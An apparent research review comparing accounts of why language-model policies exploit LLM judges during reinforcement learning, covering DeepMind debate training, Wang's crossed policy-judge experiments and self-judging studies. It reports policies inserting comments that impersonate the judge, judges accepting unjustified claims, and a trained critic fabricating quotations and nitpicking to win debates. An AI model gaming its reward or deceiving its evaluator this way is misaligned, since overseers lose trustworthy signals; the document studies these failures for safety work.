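Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a policy against a weaker judge. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, which would usually make the judge the weaker model. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The task was a private set of competition-style maths problems with known answers, which the researchers kept out of training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

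They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's yes/no verdicts and the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=(t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{a\,(1-a)}}$$

Here $t$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, $c$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $a$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right. For example, a judge that accepts 54 of 60 right answers and 8 of 40 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.71. If it later accepts 59 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.58, even though it accepts more right answers. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

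When the policy trained on this judge alone, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it began to accept claims that the policy had not justified.

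The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, and the policy hacked it faster. This result is usually cited as evidence for the gap account, but the judge account predicts it too, because the change both made the judge more error-prone and widened the policy's lead. Some details of the main experiment also fit the gap account poorly. At its peak, the policy was only about 6 points more accurate than the judge, and impersonating a judge takes no mathematical skill.

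The pace also depended on the number of training problems, which neither account covers. With the same judge and starting policy but only a fifth of the problems, everything happened sooner. A policy trained on the true answers now overfitted badly, while the judge-trained policy's reward carried over to new problems much better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions while mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

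In a post about the paper, the same team goes further and conjectures that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent". If so, using a judge more capable than the policy would only delay exploitation. Their experiments used one judge and a weakened version of it, which is too little to test the conjecture.

### Using the policy's own skill to help the judge

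If the gap is the problem, one solution is to use the policy's own skill to help the judge. Kenton and colleagues do this with debate training. The policy first acts as a solver and writes a solution. The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as a critic and writes an objection. The critic sees the question and the solution but not the solver's private reasoning. The frozen judge reads both texts before it votes. If a share $r$ of its votes favours the solution, the solver receives a reward of $r$ and the critic receives $1-r$. Both roles update the same weights, so the critic improves along with the policy. After training, the developers keep only the solver's first answer.

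Debate kept the judge's MCC stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off after its peak, whereas the baseline's declined. This matters more than the height of the peak because a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% for the policy trained alone and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

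The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers pooled three runs without debate and four with it, and had only one run on the true answers. They acknowledge that their 99.87% probability of improvement is overconfident. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training alone would postpone a decline, so some of the stability may not be due to the critic.

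With the weakened judge, the solver answered the critic in a third turn before the judge voted. This kept the judge more reliable than a critic alone did, and a critic alone did better than no critic. The three-turn version nearly matched the accuracy that the normal judge achieved with a critic. The third turn had added nothing with the normal judge in early tests, so the extra debate apparently made up for part of what the weakened judge had lost.

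The critic also exploits the judge. With no length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit objections to between 50 and 150 words, which may be too short to explain a subtle mistake. Against the weakened judge, the critic fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. After training, it nitpicked in the same way whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to argue against the solution as strongly as possible, because the reward was the same.

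A further test suggests that the critic's skill is not the main limit. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it directly for classifying them, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. A critic's knowledge helps only if the judge can recognise a good argument.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes another kind of gap, between critic and judge, and hypothesizes that debate helps if the critic classifies answers more accurately than the judge does alone. In one of its experiments, the quality of verdicts after a debate varied by no more than 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1 across two judge sizes and two prompts. The quality varied much more when the judge heard a single adviser's argument with no opposing critic. These results fit the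 hypothesis but are a weak test of it, because the critic and judge came from the same base model and probably differed little in skill.

### Two policies crossed with eight judges

Wang designed an experiment to separate the two accounts. It used two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang then trained them with GRPO against eight frozen, reference-free judges, covering 12 of the 16 possible pairings with two to four runs each.

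Judges start with different false-positive rates, so Wang measures how much of the remaining room for error the policy has used up. If the judge at first accepts a share $\text{FPR}_0$ of the policy's wrong answers and later accepts a share FPR, the fooled fraction is

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

$h$ is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. If the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers rises from 16% to 47%, $h$ is $0.31/0.84\approx 0.37$. The depth of exploitation is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150, and its pace is the step at which $h$ first stays above a threshold for two consecutive five-step windows.

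Before comparing pairings, Wang checked whether the policies were learning any maths. In the 11 pairings with acceptance records, the judge accepted a growing share of the answers to held-out problems. With the small policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for instance, acceptance rose from 57% to 91%. Average held-out accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value in any pairing, which is within the margin of error. Against the two weakest judges, the small policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% in one pairing and 2% in the other.

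In a control that used the true answers as the reward, the same training recipe raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward prevented an improvement in this policy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. It may have learned little under any reward in so short a run.

Accuracy on the training problems, however, rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang traced most of this to the way the policy samples its answers. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 13 points for the small policy and 23 points for the large one when answers were sampled randomly, but by only 0.4 and 3.5 points when the policies always chose the most likely next token. The policies had become more consistent at giving the answer they already favoured. The same thing happened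 early in training on the true answers, so it was not a sign of exploitation.

One wrong answer that fooled a judge was about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this answer 0.82.

### Where the two accounts disagreed

Wang defines the capability gap from the judge's AUROC on the policy's answers before training and the policy's own accuracy:

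$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{\text{AUROC}}{1-\text{AUROC}}-\ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

A judge with an AUROC of 0.844 and a policy that solves 33% of problems have a gap of 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40 in the judge's favour. Wang selected two comparisons before running the 3-billion-parameter judge. In each, one pairing of policy and judge had the larger gap but the less accurate judge. The gap account predicts that the policy in this pairing will take at least as long to exploit its judge as the policy in the other.

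| Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Gap | AUROC | Step at which $h$ reached 0.3 | Step at which $h$ reached 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 0.808 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |

The opposite happened in both comparisons. In the first, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead over it 2.6 times sooner at the lower threshold and 3.5 times sooner at the higher one. Wang had specified only the higher threshold in advance, but the lower one is probably more reliable, because the 7-billion-parameter judge levelled off just below 0.5 and small fluctuations determined when, or whether, it crossed 0.5.

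Across all 12 pairings, more accurate judges tended to be exploited less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the judge's AUROC and the depth of exploitation (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap between policy and judge predicted depth poorly, with a correlation of −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). The pace of exploitation had correlations of 0.51 with AUROC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero.

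However, these 12 pairings cannot formally separate the accounts. The interval for the difference between the two depth correlations reaches zero, and Wang notes that the true intervals are wider because pairings share judges and policies. The two measures are also closely related, because the gap is the judge's AUROC on a different scale minus a constant for each policy. Their rank correlation over the 12 pairings, calculated from Wang's figures, is 0.79. They differ most on the pairing of the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, which ranks second by AUROC but eighth by gap. Without that pairing, the correlations with depth would be −0.59 and −0.41.

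A judge's AUROC also depends on the policy whose answers it scores. All four judges that scored both policies had a lower AUROC on the larger policy's answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it fell from 0.740 to 0.677. A better policy's mistakes seem to be harder to spot, as the gap account would suggest, and the AUROC used to represent the judge account already includes this effect.

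Against the same judge, the larger policy was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than the smaller one to fool it, depending on the judge and the threshold. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, both policies reached the same final depth once Wang had corrected some answers that the automatic grader had wrongly marked as mistakes.

Across model families, AUROC predicted how often a judge was fooled better than size did. The Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the small policy. Their AUROCs of 0.885, 0.842 and 0.829 ranked them correctly, but the Llama and OLMo judges differed far more in training than their AUROCs suggest.

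Judges with nearly the same AUROC can also behave differently. On the larger policy's answers, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.702 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.697. The policy reached the lower threshold after 18 steps against Qwen3 and 34 against Llama, and ended with fooled fractions of 0.98 and 0.80. So even if a judge's errors determine how exploitable it is, AUROC before training describes those errors only roughly. Wang screened eight candidates for a better predictor on the first eight pairings, then tested the winner on three new judges without seeing the results in advance. AUROC ranked all three correctly and the new predictor did not, but a random ranking of three judges would be correct one time in six.

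### The case of a smaller judge

Under the gap account, the most worrying case is a judge weaker than its policy, and only one of Wang's pairings comes close. The judge in that pairing, Qwen3-0.6B, has 39% as many parameters as the larger policy, but the two were about equally skilled. The judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems and the policy solved 61%.

Wang compared it with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. The policy reached the lower threshold at about the same time against both, at 18 and 17 steps. It took longer to reach the higher threshold against the smaller judge, 30 steps compared with 21, a difference on the edge of significance. The comparison shows no effect of the gap, but it could hardly have shown one in the final depth of exploitation, because both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, with fooled fractions of 0.98 and 0.97. The two judges also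 came from different model generations.

Wang had first tried a judge that really was weaker, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, but never trained a policy with it because its AUROC was 0.581, below Wang's minimum of 0.60. Such a minimum tends to exclude the judges that the gap account is about.

### A skilled judge that does not use its skill

Other experiments can hold the gap fixed by using one model as both policy and judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model wrote several answers to each school maths problem, judged them without a reference answer, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The policy had to use a short answer format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. With Qwen3-4B in both roles, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy did not change.

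The outcome depended on the model, even though the gap between policy and judge was the same by construction. Before training, Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, while Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13%. Exploitation was also weaker with Llama. Larger judges were only slightly better at rejecting the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B, which is 3.5 times as large, still accepted 77% of them.

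The judge, Qwen3-4B, had the skill to reject these answers. It got 93% of the problems right when it solved them itself with reasoning switched on. This was more than 70 points above the policy's accuracy, yet the judge was still easy to exploit. The paper then changed only the judging procedure, using a subset of 128 problems. When told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's.

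The paper gives a simple bound that explains this. If a judge works out its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it accepts a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

$$\text{FPR}\le 1-\text{solve accuracy}$$

where solve accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. At 93%, the bound is 7%. A judge that exceeds it, as the recomputing judge did, must be letting the policy's answer influence its own.

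The bound makes the judge's skill matter again. In the paper's programming experiments, the same procedure made a judge with 8 billion parameters harder to fool, but made one with 1.7 billion slightly easier to fool because most of its own solutions were wrong. A good judge could also become easier to fool if developers give a stronger policy harder problems. Skill relative to the problems may therefore be the deciding factor for judges that solve the task first, while the judge's own errors seem to matter more when it only rates a finished answer. The procedure also needs an answer that can be matched exactly, which an essay or a robot video does not provide.

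Evidence from graded open-ended answers also suggests that the judge matters more than the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in undeserved credit for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and no growth for the smallest policy when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B 4.8%. Gao and colleagues found that the larger of two policies did not overoptimize sooner, and Raychev and colleagues saw gains from larger judges even when the judge was already larger than the policy. However, none of these experiments measured the gap in skill, so the gap might still have an effect when a policy is much further ahead of its judge.

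### What a decisive test would need

A decisive experiment would need judges that are clearly less skilled than their policies and judges that are clearly more skilled. Four policies and four judges at the same four evenly spaced skill levels would give 16 pairings, including four in which policy and judge are equally skilled. If exploitation depends only on the skill gap, it should be similar in those four pairings. If it depends only on the judge's skill, it should fall from the weakest of those pairs to the strongest, and all four policies should exploit a given judge about equally.

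The judges should come from one family and release, because Wang's results differ so much between families. Their skill also needs a measure that does not depend on the policy, such as the share of problems each judge solves alone or its AUROC on the same set of answers. Wang recorded the solve rate for only two judges.

The task has to be hard enough that the weaker judges make many mistakes, but easy enough that they still rank answers better than chance. Otherwise they would either fail an entry test like Wang's or accept nearly everything within a few steps, which would hide any difference in depth. Every policy also needs a run on the true reward that produces a measurable improvement. As in a test of policy size, all the policies should start with the same success rate on their training problems.

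Finally, the experiment should include judges that reason or solve the problem before giving a verdict. Wang's largest judge had 8 billion parameters, and the policies trained for at most 250 steps. Kenton and colleagues used far more capable models, but only one policy. Repeating the crossed design with several policies and judges that capable would show whether the judge's advantage over its policy matters more once the judge can check an answer and does so.
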